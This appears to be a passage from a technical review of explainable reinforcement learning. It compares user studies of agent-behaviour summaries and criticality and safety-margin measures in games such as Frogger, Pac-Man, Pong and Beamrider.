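People also need to compare agents when one is an updated version of the other. In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) studied whether people can tell if their own feedback has improved an agent. The agent moved around a small board, collecting coloured balls and avoiding lava. Participants watched it and corrected moves they disagreed with. The program then chose an updated policy from a set of trained policies, based on how well it matched the corrections, so the update could be better or worse than the old policy.

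This happened five times. Each time, participants in three groups saw the old and new policies side by side and chose whether to keep the old one or accept the new one. One group saw them on the board where they had given the feedback, another on a random board, and the third on a board where the two policies' scores differed most. A control group saw no comparison and received every update automatically. After exclusions, the analysis covered 280 of the 308 people recruited.

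| Correct judgements | Same board | Board with the largest difference |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful updates, judged by average score on 18 boards | 42.0% | 72.7% |
| Helpful updates, judged by score on the feedback board | 89.8% | 77.7% |

The same board was best for judging whether the agent had improved on that board. But people who saw only the same board did worse than chance at recognising updates that were harmful in general. They tended to accept updates, even though the researchers had told them that an update could make the agent worse. Seeing the board with the largest difference reduced this bias. Participants who saw it also ended up with agents that scored higher, averaging 9.77, compared with 9.02 for the random-board group and 8.11 for the control group.

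An extreme example could also mislead. Suppose an update gains one point on 17 boards and loses ten on the last. The update is better on average, but the board with the largest difference would make it look harmful. This doesn't seem to have been a serious problem in the study, since the group that saw the board with the largest difference was also slightly better at judging helpful updates across all 18 boards.

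The evidence for the main comparison is probably weaker than its p-value of 0.003 suggests. The published test statistic is too large to come from one score per participant, so the test must have counted each person's choices separately, even though choices by the same person are not independent evidence.

The method is also harder to use outside an experiment, because Solomon and colleagues selected the board using the task's true reward, not the agents' action values. People often give feedback because nobody has managed to write down a reward that captures what they want, and in that case this selection rule can't be used. Selecting boards by the agents' action values, as DISAGREEMENTS does, would avoid the problem but would depend on the accuracy of those values.

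### Confidence and satisfaction

Most of these studies also asked people how confident they were in their answers or how satisfied they were with the summaries. These self-reports were a poor guide to how much the summaries had helped.

| Comparison | Accuracy | What participants reported |
|---|---|---|
| HIGHLIGHTS against random clips, second Pac-Man experiment | better | no significant difference in confidence |
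| Important against random clips, selecting objects | better | more satisfied with important clips |
| DISAGREEMENTS against HIGHLIGHTS, Frogger | better | no significant difference in confidence or satisfaction |
| Board with the largest difference against same board | better across 18 boards | no significant difference in satisfaction |

In the second Pac-Man experiment, people comparing the agents trained for 200 and 2,000 games were more confident with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV than with HIGHLIGHTS, but not significantly more accurate. Amir and Amir suggest that people may consider a short summary sufficient because they don't know what it leaves out.

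People preferred HIGHLIGHTS to random clips for the best Pac-Man agent, with a median rating of 6 on a scale where 4 was neutral and 7 meant that HIGHLIGHTS was more helpful. The HIGHLIGHTS summary showed this agent luring ghosts and then eating them, which only some random summaries did. For the two weaker agents, the preference was not significant. They had fewer skills to show, and their less accurate action values may also have led HIGHLIGHTS to choose worse clips.

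In the study of updates, people who saw the same board agreed more strongly that the explanations helped them see how their feedback had changed the agent. The comparison did show them the change on that board, but it didn't help them see whether the change was an improvement elsewhere. A designer who chose between the two displays by asking users which they preferred could easily pick the one that lets more harmful updates through.

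### Written summaries instead of clips

The gap between preference and accuracy also matters when judging a newer alternative to clips. The 2026 AAMAS conference version of *From Actions to Words* describes SySLLM, which uses a language model to summarise an agent's behaviour in writing. Fixed rules first turn each observation and action into a sentence, such as one describing an agent that faces a locked door and has a key to its left. The language model, GPT-4 Turbo, then searches these descriptions from many runs for patterns. It writes several summaries, and the program selects one that is neither the most typical nor the most unusual.

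The user study compared these texts with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV videos of agents that had to find a key and unlock a door. One agent headed efficiently for its target, one could see only a small area around itself, and one acted at random. The researchers recruited 200 people and analysed the answers of 192. Participants watched two minutes of an agent's behaviour, rated a written summary and a video summary of it, and then said which was better for understanding the agent. 75.5% of them chose the written summary, which also received higher ratings for qualities such as clarity, completeness and usefulness.

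In a separate task, participants received either a text summary or a highlights video of an agent and had to decide which of three short recordings showed the same agent. Both groups did better than chance, and their accuracy did not differ significantly for any of the three agents. The preprint of *From Actions to Words* gives odds ratios of 0.58, 0.76 and 1.39, which fall on both sides of 1. However, people with the text summary were significantly more confident for the short-sighted agent (p = 0.0008).

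The two formats may still differ in how informative they are. With roughly 96 people per format, the study could have missed a moderate difference, and the three agents differed so much that a rough impression may have been enough to recognise them. The study also had no group that saw random clips, so it doesn't show whether selecting highlights helped in this task.

People's comments help explain their preference. Some said they had to interpret the videos themselves, while the text gave them an interpretation. Several liked that the text explained why the agent acted as it did. One participant thought it revealed code the agent was using, such as a rule to turn right at every wall. But the language model was given only descriptions of the agent's behaviour and rewards, and nothing from inside the agent's neural network. Its explanations are therefore inferences from behaviour, which a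 viewer could also make, and the identification task didn't test whether these explanations were correct.

The researchers checked SySLLM's summaries against the judgement of six graduate students with experience in reinforcement learning, who watched videos of the agents and wrote their own summaries. With half credit for partial matches, SySLLM's summaries covered 84% of the students' points on average, and the students accepted 84% of the points in SySLLM's summaries. Coverage was lowest, at 69%, for the efficient key-finding agent, one of the three agents in the user study. All three students who assessed an agent in another environment rejected the statement in SySLLM's summary that the agent frequently checked for walls in its path and in neighbouring squares.

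A false statement like this is hard to detect in fluent text, whereas a video clip at least shows something the agent really did. The researchers suggest adding clips from the agent's runs as evidence for each pattern the text describes. Viewers could then watch the agent near walls to test a claim that it checks for them.

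## The three kinds of metric compared in one user study

The experiments on value differences could show that important moments are better than random ones, but not whether rare, uncertain or high-valued moments would have worked as well. In their 2020 Frogger study, Sequeira and Gervasio compared summaries based on visit counts, uncertainty about actions and value extremes, using the same three agents and questions for each.

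### Three agents with known faults

In this version of Frogger, a player completes a level by getting two frogs to the lilypads, after which the cars and logs speed up. The player has three lives and loses one when a car hits the frog, when the frog ends up in the river or drifts off the screen on a log, or when the player uses up the 100 moves allowed for a level.

Sequeira and Gervasio tuned the optimised agent's vision by trial and error until it played very well. The high-vision agent could see cars in its own lane from 140 pixels away instead of 60 (one jump covers 40 pixels). This was a handicap because the agent's state records that a car is in view but not how far away it is, so a distant car looked the same as one about to hit the frog. The fear-water agent had normal vision, but its penalty for dying in the river was twice the reward for reaching a lilypad. It also started training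 with all action values at zero, while the other two agents started with optimistic values of 5,000, which encouraged them to explore.

The faults produced very different results in the 2,000 test games:

| Agent | Average level reached | Lives lost in the river | Lives lost to cars | Lives lost by running out of moves | Lives lost per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised | 4.6 | 2,395 | 1,051 | 14 | 1.7 |
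| High-vision | 2.0 | 411 | 888 | 3,027 | 2.2 |
| Fear-water | 1.0 | 0 | 3,604 | 2,396 | 3.0 |

The high-vision agent lost 70% of its lives by running out of moves, mostly because it crossed the road cautiously. The fear-water agent never fell into the river. It usually reached the strip of grass in front of it, then went back into the traffic and died, because it rated every other action above jumping north.

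### Eleven summaries and four questions

The study compared 11 kinds of summary. Six each showed four clips of one kind: frequent states, infrequent states, states where the agent's choice of action was certain, states where it was uncertain, local maxima, or local minima. Three each showed two clips from each end of one scale, such as two frequent and two infrequent states. One showed six clips, one of each kind. The last showed a continuous sequence from a minimum to a maximum.

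Sequeira and Gervasio recruited 82 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and used an incomplete-block design, in which each participant saw six randomly chosen kinds of summary out of 11. Watching all 11 kinds for all three agents would have meant 33 videos, which a pilot study suggested was too many, and showing each person only one kind would have wasted the time they spent learning the game. For each kind, the participant saw videos of all three agents side by side, in random positions and with the score, level and remaining lives hidden.

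After watching the three videos, participants answered four questions about each agent:

- Where does the player normally spend more time?
- Where does the player need more practice?
- Is the player capable of reaching advanced levels?
- Does the player need help to be better at the game?

For the first two questions, participants could select any of four regions, which were the river, the grass in the middle, the road and the grass at the bottom. For the other two questions, they rated their agreement from 1 to 5. They were told to judge how each player would play in general, not just in the clips. They also rated their confidence in their answers.

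The researchers excluded five people who got at most two of five quiz questions right or finished in under six minutes. Together, the remaining 77 participants gave 36 to 50 sets of answers for each kind of summary.

### Comparing the answers with the agents' results

To score the answers about advanced levels, Sequeira and Gervasio compared the average ratings of the three agents with the average levels they reached. For the question about help, they used the number of lives lost per game. They turned each set of three averages into shares that add up to 1, using a softmax, and measured how far the two sets of shares differed. The measure was the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

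JSD = ½ Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ/mᵢ)

Here pᵢ is agent i's share according to the ratings, qᵢ is its share according to the results, and mᵢ is the average of the two. The divergence is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. Suppose one of three agents has the whole share according to the results. If viewers can't tell the agents apart and give each a third, the divergence is 0.46. If they give the whole share to one of the other agents, it is 1. The divergence can't exceed two thirds if viewers rate the right agent highest.

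A softmax gives the largest share to the highest average. The score for advanced levels therefore depends mainly on whether viewers recognised the best agent, and the score for help depends mainly on whether they recognised the worst.

For the questions about regions, the researchers used the same divergence to compare people's selections with the time each agent spent in each region or the number of deaths there. The last two columns of the table average these scores over the three agents.

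| Summary | Advanced levels | Needs help | Time spent | Needs practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Infrequent | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| Frequent and infrequent | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Certain | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| Uncertain | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| Certain and uncertain | 0.23 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.44 |
| Maxima | 0.28 | 0.03 | 0.46 | 0.34 |
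| Minima | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Maxima and minima | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| One of every kind | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| Sequence | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.32 |

The scores have no margins of error. Sequeira and Gervasio found that different summaries led to different answers, but they did not test whether one summary led to significantly more accurate answers than another. They also chose the thresholds for high and low divergence during the analysis, to pick out the results worth discussing. A difference as small as 0.06 versus 0.12 may be due to chance, though one as large as 0.06 versus 0.92 probably isn't.

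The ranking scores also seem to magnify small differences. A plain softmax of the average ratings can't produce a score of 0.92, because the score would be only 0.82 even if every participant had given the fear-water agent the top rating for reaching advanced levels and the other two the bottom rating. The calculation must have exaggerated the differences between averages, for example by using a low softmax temperature. Where participants rated two agents almost equally, a slight shift in the averages could change the score a lot.

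### How opposite extremes corrected each other

People who saw clips of infrequent states misjudged which agent could get furthest, while those who saw frequent states misjudged which agent most needed help. Only the optimised agent's frequent states included the river, and people who saw these clips recognised that it could get furthest. Their error about which agent needed help came mainly from their ratings of the high-vision and fear-water agents, probably because the high-vision agent's frequent states show it hesitating among cars, which can look as bad as the fear-water agent's play.

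Infrequent states had the reverse effect. The score of 0.92 means viewers must have rated the wrong agent highest for reaching advanced levels, presumably the high-vision agent. Clips of its rare states on the river show the frog jumping between logs after it has crossed the road, so they leave out the slow road crossing, where this agent loses most of its lives. Viewers still thought the fear-water agent most needed help.

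With two clips of each kind, viewers could see the high-vision agent both on the road and on the river, and the score was 0.06 on both questions. This combined summary was slightly worse than frequent states for identifying the best agent and slightly worse than infrequent states for identifying the worst, but it avoided both large errors. It was also clearly the best summary for judging where the agents needed practice.

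Pairing also helped with value maxima and minima. Minima alone scored 0.51 and 0.53, about what we would expect if viewers couldn't tell the agents apart. The minima of the optimised and high-vision agents were mostly at the bottom of the screen, where every frog starts, however well the agent plays. Maxima showed both of these agents one jump from a lilypad, so people could tell that the fear-water agent was worse but found it harder to tell which of the other two was better. Together, maxima and minima scored 0.10 and 0.04.

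Sequeira and Gervasio conclude that a summary needs to balance good and bad moments. Clips of an agent's successes don't show where it needs improvement, and clips of its failures can make all agents look equally weak. But their results for certain and uncertain states fit this conclusion less well. Certain states alone scored 0.09 and 0.02 on the two questions, while certain and uncertain states together scored 0.23 and 0.06 (lower is better). If we add the two ranking scores, certain states come first of all 11 summaries, just ahead of frequent and infrequent states together.

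The reason may be what the agents happened to be certain about. Most of the states where the optimised agent was certain were on the river, while the fear-water agent was certain only about avoiding cars. Clips of these states would show the best agent on the logs and the worst one on the road. In another game, an agent could be as certain about a bad habit as about a skill, and this advantage would disappear.

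Certain states were much less useful for other judgements. For the high-vision agent, they scored 0.70 on where it spent its time and 0.63 on where it needed practice, compared with 0.30 and 0.04 for frequent and infrequent states together. The best summary for ranking agents may therefore be a poor choice for finding what to fix.

### Why one clip of everything did poorly

A summary with one clip of every kind scored only 0.52 and 0.24 on the ranking questions, even though it had six clips instead of four. Participants were also least confident after watching it. Sequeira and Gervasio suggest that the variety confused people, and that showing infrequent or uncertain situations in half the clips made them underestimate the agents.

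The second suggestion can't be the whole explanation, because the three paired summaries also took half their clips from the unfavourable end of the scale and did much better. Confusion is more plausible. Viewers of the mixed summary saw one example of each kind and did not know why any clip had been included, so they couldn't tell whether a mistake was typical of the agent or rare. A pattern is easier to notice with two clips from each end of one scale. Sequeira and Gervasio propose adding short descriptions of what the clips are meant to convey. If confusion is the problem, labels such as "rare situation" might make the mixed summary much more useful, but the study did not test this.

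The mixed summary also did less badly on other measures than on the ranking scores. It had the second-best average for judging where agents spent their time. Another analysis measured the distance, from 0 to 1, between people's ratings of each agent separately and that agent's performance. For advanced levels, the ratings were only slightly further from performance with the mixed summary than with the pairs. The distance for the optimised agent was 0.38 with the mixed summary and 0.31 to 0.35 with the pairs. For the high-vision agent, it was 0.75 with the mixed summary and 0.71 to 0.73 with the pairs. The gap in the ranking scores may be much larger partly because the calculation magnifies small differences.

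The single sequence did nearly as well as the best pairs, with scores of 0.12 and 0.02. Unlike separate clips, it showed how the agent got from one part of the game to another. Participants were significantly more confident after watching it than after watching the mixed summary (p = 0.00075), although the overall effect of the summaries on confidence was not significant at the study's 1% threshold (p = 0.047).

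The sequence also led people to overrate the high-vision agent. Their ratings of its ability to reach advanced levels were a distance of 0.91 from its actual performance, compared with about 0.5 for people who saw minima, uncertain states or frequent states. A sequence that ends at a maximum shows the agent succeeding once, but not how often it runs out of moves first.

### What the fear-water scores measure

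When Sequeira and Gervasio compared each agent's ratings with its own performance, the fear-water agent had a distance of 0.98 or 0.99 for every summary, on both questions. The scoring method would have produced this result almost regardless of the ratings, so it is weak evidence that no summary conveyed how badly the agent played.

The method treats ratings and results as two normal distributions and computes the Hellinger distance H between them:

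H² = 1 − √(2σ₁σ₂ / (σ₁² + σ₂²)) × exp(−(μ₁ − μ₂)² / (4(σ₁² + σ₂²)))

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the averages, and σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations. The fear-water agent reached level 1 and lost exactly three lives in every test game, so its results had no spread. If σ₂ approaches zero, H approaches 1 even when the two averages are equal. For example, H is 0.99 for two distributions with the same average if one is a ten-thousandth as wide as the other. Participants could have scored well only if they all gave almost the same rating. The ranking scores are better evidence for this agent, and they show that several summaries led people to recognise that it needed the most help.

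The scores for practice have a different problem because Sequeira and Gervasio based them on the number of deaths in each region. They say that the fear-water agent's main difficulty is jumping onto logs, and that viewers wrongly thought it needed practice everywhere. But the agent never died in the river because it refused to go there, so a participant who correctly answered "the river" would have been marked wrong. This may be why no summary did better than 0.44 for this agent.

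Participants also could not have known that the word "practice" made less sense for this agent than for a human. The page called the agents "players" because Sequeira and Gervasio wanted people to think they were watching humans. A human who avoids the river might improve by practising there, but the fear-water agent would need different rewards, since more training with the same ones would continue to punish it heavily for falling in.

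Hiding that the agents were AI kept people's opinions about AI from influencing their answers, but it also encouraged them to judge the agents by what they expected of human players. Sequeira and Gervasio acknowledge that these expectations may have led to mistakes.

### How far the results apply

Participants always saw the three agents together. A clumsy agent looks worse beside a good one, and Sequeira and Gervasio warn that seeing the best and worst play on the same page may have created false expectations about the others. They analysed the rankings partly for this reason, after finding that ratings of individual agents often disagreed with performance. The rankings show how people choose between agents, but someone deciding whether a single agent is good enough to use would have nothing to compare it with.

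The choice of clips also mattered much more for some agents than for others, accounting for roughly a third or more of the variation in ratings of the optimised and high-vision agents but only 7% for the fear-water agent. Sequeira and Gervasio attribute the low figure to the fear-water agent's limited behaviour, which left few differences for a summary to show. An agent with one simple fault may look much the same in any summary, while the choice of clips matters most for agents that are good at some things and bad at others.

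All three agents played one simple game, Frogger, which has clearly separate regions. Where an agent spends its time on the screen is a good clue to its ability, because a frog that never reaches the river can't score. This probably favoured frequent states, which show where an agent usually is. A clip of a car on a motorway or a robot arm at a workbench might reveal much less about the agent's ability.

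The study included neither random clips nor state importance, so it can't show whether frequency, uncertainty and value extremes improve on either. Leaving out state importance matters because the other metrics can miss states that state importance finds. In the courier's exploratory log, for example, visit counts, evenness and value extremes all miss the Bridge.

### Later comparisons on the same agents

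Septon and colleagues compared state importance with frequency in a Pac-Man game and a driving game. Their frequency summaries used moments drawn at random from the agent's play, so common states were more likely to appear. Participants had to work out the agent's priorities, such as whether it favored eating ordinary pills or power pills. The analysis covered 159 people for Pac-Man and 127 for driving, with four groups for each game.

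In Pac-Man, people who saw important states did significantly better than those who saw frequency-sampled ones (p = 0.002). In the driving game, the two groups did not differ significantly. Septon and colleagues suggest that motorway driving varies too little for the choice of states to matter. Their formula for state importance also differed between the two games, which may partly explain the different results.

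In Pac-Man, participants did better with important states but still didn't always understand the agent. One agent valued blue ghosts only slightly more than ordinary pills. When participants saw important states, 30% of their answers about this preference were correct, compared with 12% when they saw frequency-sampled states. Guessing would have given about 33%, since there were three possible answers, including that the agent was indifferent.

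The two other groups in each game saw still images of the selected states with bars showing how much reward of each type the agent expected. Both did better than the groups without bars, and the rule for selecting states no longer made a significant difference overall. The bars nearly revealed the answer, since they displayed the preferences people had to identify. Choosing good states may therefore matter most when viewers see only the agent's behaviour.

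In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023) tried three ways of choosing states for a different kind of clip. Each clip showed what a driving agent did alongside what would have happened if it had first taken its second-best action. The main study chose states where the two paths ended in states with very different values. They rejected the gap between action values because the agent tended to return to its original path straight after the forced action, so the two paths looked almost identical. They note that this depends on the task. The courier's Bridge has the highest state importance, but the second-best action there is to wait, so the comparison would show one courier arriving a step later than the other.

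Amitai and colleagues also repeated the main study with frequency-sampled states. When these states were informative, all the types of explanation helped. When they were less informative, only the clips combined with reward bars did better than chance. The researchers did not test the selection rules against each other in one experiment, so the comparison is indirect, but the results suggest that a carefully designed explanation can fail because it is attached to an uninformative state.

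*Comparing explanations in RL* (Pierson, Arendt and colleagues, 2024) appears to build on Pierson's master's thesis, *The Impact of Different Summaries as Reinforcement Learning Explanations on Human Performance*. The thesis compared ways of presenting information rather than interestingness metrics. It used a modified version of HIGHLIGHTS-DIV both to make videos and to collect data about how agents played Ms. Pac-Man. Its 232 participants saw a video summary, an explanation based on the data, or both. They then predicted the agents' next moves, identified important regions and risks, and judged the agents' overall ability.

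The data-based explanations led to more correct answers than the videos, although which explanation helped more depended on the context. Pierson also found that people's trust in an assessment didn't directly match how well they did. The study suggests that clips of frequent, uncertain or important states might all be more useful with figures alongside, but it doesn't show which kind of state makes better clips. After the Frogger study, Sequeira and Gervasio had similarly proposed adding measures of overall performance so that viewers don't have to guess it from a few moments.

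*Domain-driven Metrics for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adapts the Frogger analyses of visit counts, certainty and value extremes to evaluate learning algorithms in a simulated epidemic. It takes sequences that end at a local maximum and uses knowledge of epidemics to judge from the final state how well the algorithm has done. This check can reveal an agent that has learned to prefer a bad outcome, but it doesn't test what a viewer would understand from a clip.

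Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) describe a more direct way to test this in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*. They trained Ms. Pac-Man agents with four reward functions: one each for eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, and losing a life quickly. They then asked 100 people to identify an agent's goal from an explanation of its behaviour. The correct answer is the goal the agent was trained on, so the researchers don't have to infer it from figures such as deaths per region.

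| Explanation | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% |
| Description and chart of the rewards it expects | 34.9% |
| Description of its next action | 28.7% |
| Map of the parts of the screen that influence its next action | 22.5% |

Guessing would give 25% accuracy. Towers and colleagues conclude that only the video did better than chance across the goals. Accuracy with the chart of expected rewards came mainly from the agent whose goal was to lose lives, the only one with negative expected rewards. For the other three goals, accuracy with the chart was close to chance.

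Confidence was again an unreliable sign of accuracy. Accuracy rose with confidence among people who saw the video, but fell with confidence among those given descriptions of the next action. All four explanations started from the same 20 game situations, so the study compared formats, not metrics. The same test could compare clips of frequent, uncertain, extreme and important states. Including the agent that tries to die would help check whether viewers recognize an agent's actual goal or assume the goal they expect a player to have.

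## Checking flagged states against simulated outcomes

User studies test what people learn from flagged states, but not whether the agent's choices in those states affect the outcome. A narrow escape may look decisive even if every available action would have led to safety. To measure the effect of the agent's choices, researchers have to change its actions in a simulator and see how much reward it loses.

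Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a measure for this called *true criticality*, which they adapted from Huang and colleagues' work on critical states. It is the reward an agent can expect to lose if random actions replace its next n actions:

true criticality = (expected reward if the agent follows its policy) − (expected reward if it first takes n random actions)

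After the random actions, the agent follows its policy again. Each random action is equally likely to be any of those available, including the one the agent would have chosen. The result is in the task's units, such as points in a game, so people can interpret it without knowing how the agent works.

### Random actions in the courier's world

A courier that takes one random action on the Bridge is equally likely to go forward, wait or step sideways. If it acts optimally afterwards, it loses 0, 1 or 39 points, so the true criticality is the average loss, 13.33. At the Fork it loses 0, 0 or 1 point, so the true criticality is 0.33.

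Huang and colleagues' formula, the highest action value minus the average action value, gives the same numbers. The two measures agree whenever the action values are correct and the agent takes the best action at every step except the random one.

They no longer agree when the courier takes several random actions in a row:

| State | One random action | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dock | 0.67 | 1.44 | 2.19 |
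| Corridor | 1.00 | 1.67 | 5.15 |
| Fork | 0.33 | 9.33 | 15.52 |
| Bridge | 13.33 | 18.11 | 21.30 |
| Gate | 1.00 | 5.78 | 8.96 |

The Fork is the least critical state when the courier takes one random action there, but the second most critical when it takes two in a row. This is because the first action has a two-thirds chance of taking the courier onto the Bridge, where it acts at random again. Metrics that compare the actions in a single state can't detect this, since they measure the effect of only one mistake.

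### The cost of measuring it

The courier's world is small enough to calculate these losses exactly, but a game with three actions has nearly two quadrillion possible sequences of 32 actions. *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (Grushin, Woods and colleagues, 2024) therefore estimates the loss by sampling. A program saves the game at a chosen moment, lets the agent play on and records its reward. It then reloads the saved moment, substitutes random actions, returns control to the agent and records the reward again. It repeats this at least ten times, until the average loss is within 0.2 of the true value with 95% confidence. Each trial lasts up to 459 steps, because later rewards carry less than 1% of the weight of immediate ones.

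The most critical states tend to need the most trials. To estimate the effect of one random action this precisely, the program would need about 32,000 trials on the Bridge, where losses range from 0 to 39, but only about 25 at the Fork.

The method also needs a simulator that can return to a saved state, or one that always responds the same way to the same actions, so that the program can replay the run from the start. Collecting the data for four agents took about a week on a desktop computer with one graphics card, which is too slow for supervising an agent as it works.

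Grushin and colleagues therefore use quick scores as proxies for true criticality. They use state importance for agents that learn action values, and the difference between the highest and lowest log-probabilities for agents that learn only action probabilities.

Earlier evaluations had also tested such scores by replacing actions, but only at the highest-scoring moments. They could reveal false alarms but tended to miss false negatives, which are low-scoring moments where a mistake would seriously worsen the outcome.

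### From a proxy to a safety margin

A *safety margin* is the number of random actions an agent can take in a row before its expected loss exceeds a tolerance the user chooses. With a tolerance of 5 points, the courier's exact margin is 0 on the Bridge, 1 at the Fork and the Gate, 2 in the Corridor and 4 at the Dock.

Grushin and colleagues estimated margins from a proxy in two Atari games, Pong and the shooting game Beamrider. They trained two agents for each game, one with APE-X, which learns action values, and one with A3C, which learns action probabilities. For each agent, they took one moment from each of 1,000 runs and measured its proxy score and true criticality for 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 random actions. High proxy scores are rare, so they picked half the moments at random and chose the other half to cover the full range of scores.

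The program uses these measurements to estimate how true criticality is distributed at each proxy score, and finds the 95th percentile, the loss that only 5% of moments should exceed. Suppose the 95th percentile at one proxy score is 0.2 points for one random action, 0.4 for two, 0.9 for four and 1.6 for eight. A user with a tolerance of 1 point then gets a safety margin of four random actions. The program stores the margins in a table, so a running agent only has to calculate its proxy score and look up the margin.

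On held-out moments, the loss stayed within the estimated 95th percentile in 93% to 100% of cases, depending on the agent, the game and the number of random actions. This shows that the percentiles were about right, but not that the proxies were good, because a proxy unrelated to true criticality could pass the same check by giving every moment the same conservative margin.

Interpolating between the numbers of actions tested in the table can also be misleading. For the APE-X agent in Pong, the estimated loss was almost always lower after 32 random actions than after 16. If losses can fall as the number of actions rises, an untested number could be more dangerous than the tested numbers on either side.

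### How well the proxies did

The relationship between proxy and true criticality was noisy. The A3C agent for Pong won nearly every point, yet its proxy seemed to underestimate the importance of some situations with mid-range scores. An agent can evidently play very well even when its proxy scores are poor for selecting important states.

For Beamrider, Grushin and colleagues also examined the moments before the agent lost its ship. They calculated average safety margins over 100 runs per agent:

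| Agent | Tolerance | One step before | Two steps before | Four steps before | Average over all steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APE-X | 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| APE-X | 1.0 | 2.00 | 2.50 | 4.50 | 4.72 |
| A3C | 0.5 | 0.53 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 3.09 |
| A3C | 1.0 | 2.48 | 4.00 | 3.42 | 9.20 |

Margins were lower than average just before a loss, which suggests that they could be used to alert a supervisor. But four steps before a loss, the APE-X agent's margin was still close to its average, so the alert would come at most a few steps ahead, which is a fraction of a second in an arcade game.

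One step before a loss, the proxy score was in the top 5% of all scores in 47% of cases for A3C and 22% for APE-X. We would expect about 5% from a score unrelated to danger. Even so, a supervisor who watched only the top 5% of moments would have missed more than half of the A3C agent's losses and more than three quarters of the APE-X agent's. Grushin and colleagues say that supervising 5% of decisions could prevent about half of an agent's errors. That estimate reflects only the A3C result, and the experiment didn't test whether intervening would have saved the ship.

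True criticality can also miss states where the agent has learned the wrong action, because it compares random actions with whatever the agent would have done. If a courier has wrongly learned to step sideways on the Bridge, and one random action there would improve its expected reward by 12.67 points, the true criticality is -12.67 even though the courier needs help there. Grushin and colleagues argue that a proxy often stays high in such cases, because the agent has learned from similar situations that the choice matters. Comparing random actions with a perfect policy would fix the problem, but someone would first have to find that policy.

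They also considered the variance of the reward, which Amir and Amir had suggested as a possible improvement on state importance. Suppose that one of 21 actions earns 100 points and the other 20 lose 100. On average, a random action earns about 190 points less than the best action, and the variance is about 1,814. If the rewards are instead spread evenly from -100 to 100, a random action earns only 100 points less on average, but the variance is about 3,667. Variance would therefore rank the two situations in the wrong order.

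### Resampling a search agent's own choices

Shen and colleagues measured something similar in a language-model agent that answers questions by searching the web. They took 294 states from 70 questions and sampled alternative actions in each from the agent's policy. After each sampled action, the agent continued without randomness, so only the choice in that state varied. They defined a state's criticality as the standard deviation of the final reward across these actions.

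In over half the states, the choice of action had almost no effect on the result. In about 10%, the standard deviation was above 0.4. If the reward were 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, this would mean that between 20% and 80% of the sampled actions led to a correct answer.

Choosing search terms or a page to open tended to matter more than reading a page or writing the answer, and the first few steps tended to matter more than later ones. For example, if the question is where a historian's husband studied, a bad search can lead the agent to the wrong man, while most summaries of the right page would include his university. But neither the type of action nor its position was enough to identify the critical states.

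The critical states also had higher entropy (p = 0.002). A random critical state has higher entropy than a random uncritical one about 71% of the time (Cliff's delta = 0.42), so entropy is a useful but unreliable proxy here. Shen and colleagues used entropy to choose states in which to try alternative actions during training. When they chose the states at random instead, the agent's average score on seven sets of questions fell from 58.4 to 56.2.

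This seems to contradict the low-entropy rule for agents trained with maximum-entropy reinforcement learning. Part of the explanation is that the two approaches cover different mistakes. Shen and colleagues sample only actions that the agent is likely to take. If it always takes the same action in a state, the result can't vary, however bad the alternatives are. On the Bridge, for example, the softmax courier almost never steps sideways at temperature 1, so the standard deviation of its reward is only 0.44, although the true criticality for one random action is 13.33. At temperature 20, it sometimes steps sideways, and the standard deviation rises to 9.7.

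Whether an agent has low or high entropy in an important state can also depend on what it has learned. A maximum-entropy agent has low entropy in a critical state if it has learned which actions are much better than the others. A search agent may face an equally important choice without having learned which search will work, so it spreads its probability over several searches and has high entropy.

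### Models that learn which steps matter

*EDGE* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2021) finds important steps by training a separate model to predict the final reward from recordings of an agent's runs. The last part of the model is a weighted sum with one weight per time step, so the weights indicate which steps contribute most to the prediction. The method doesn't need access to the agent's policy or values.

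A test on Pong used one explanation method to find the 30 steps that most often mattered in games the agent had won, then made the agent act randomly at those steps in 500 new games. The agent's win rate fell by 65 percentage points, compared with 20 to 30 points when other explanation methods chose the steps. The advantage was much smaller in a game where a simulated runner has to get past a blocker. There, the win rate fell by 35 points, compared with 29 to 34 for the other methods.

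EDGE learns from a fixed set of recordings. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the accuracy of such methods depends heavily on the quality of their recordings, which limits what the methods can show about states missing from them.

*StateMask* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) instead finds important states by experiment. At each step, a second network, the mask, either keeps the agent's action or replaces it with a random one. Training rewards the mask for replacing actions as often as possible while keeping the agent's total reward about the same. The important steps are those where the trained mask keeps the agent's action. A random action here always differs from the agent's own choice, so the courier would lose 20 points on average from one random action on the Bridge, instead of 13.33.

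Cheng and colleagues compared StateMask with EDGE and two scores based on values. They disrupted the agent's actions at the 10% of steps that each method rated most important and recorded the change in its winning rate, in percentage points:

| Game | State value | Best minus average | EDGE | StateMask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | -0.4 | -36.2 | -63.0 | -84.9 |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass (runner and blocker) | -14.8 | -28.9 | -2.6 | -35.9 |
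| Connect 4 | -26.3 | -22.6 | -33.3 | -35.4 |
| DouDizhu (card game) | -18.6 | -25.2 | -0.3 | -29.9 |
| StarCraft II | -77.3 | -72.0 | -70.0 | -83.0 |

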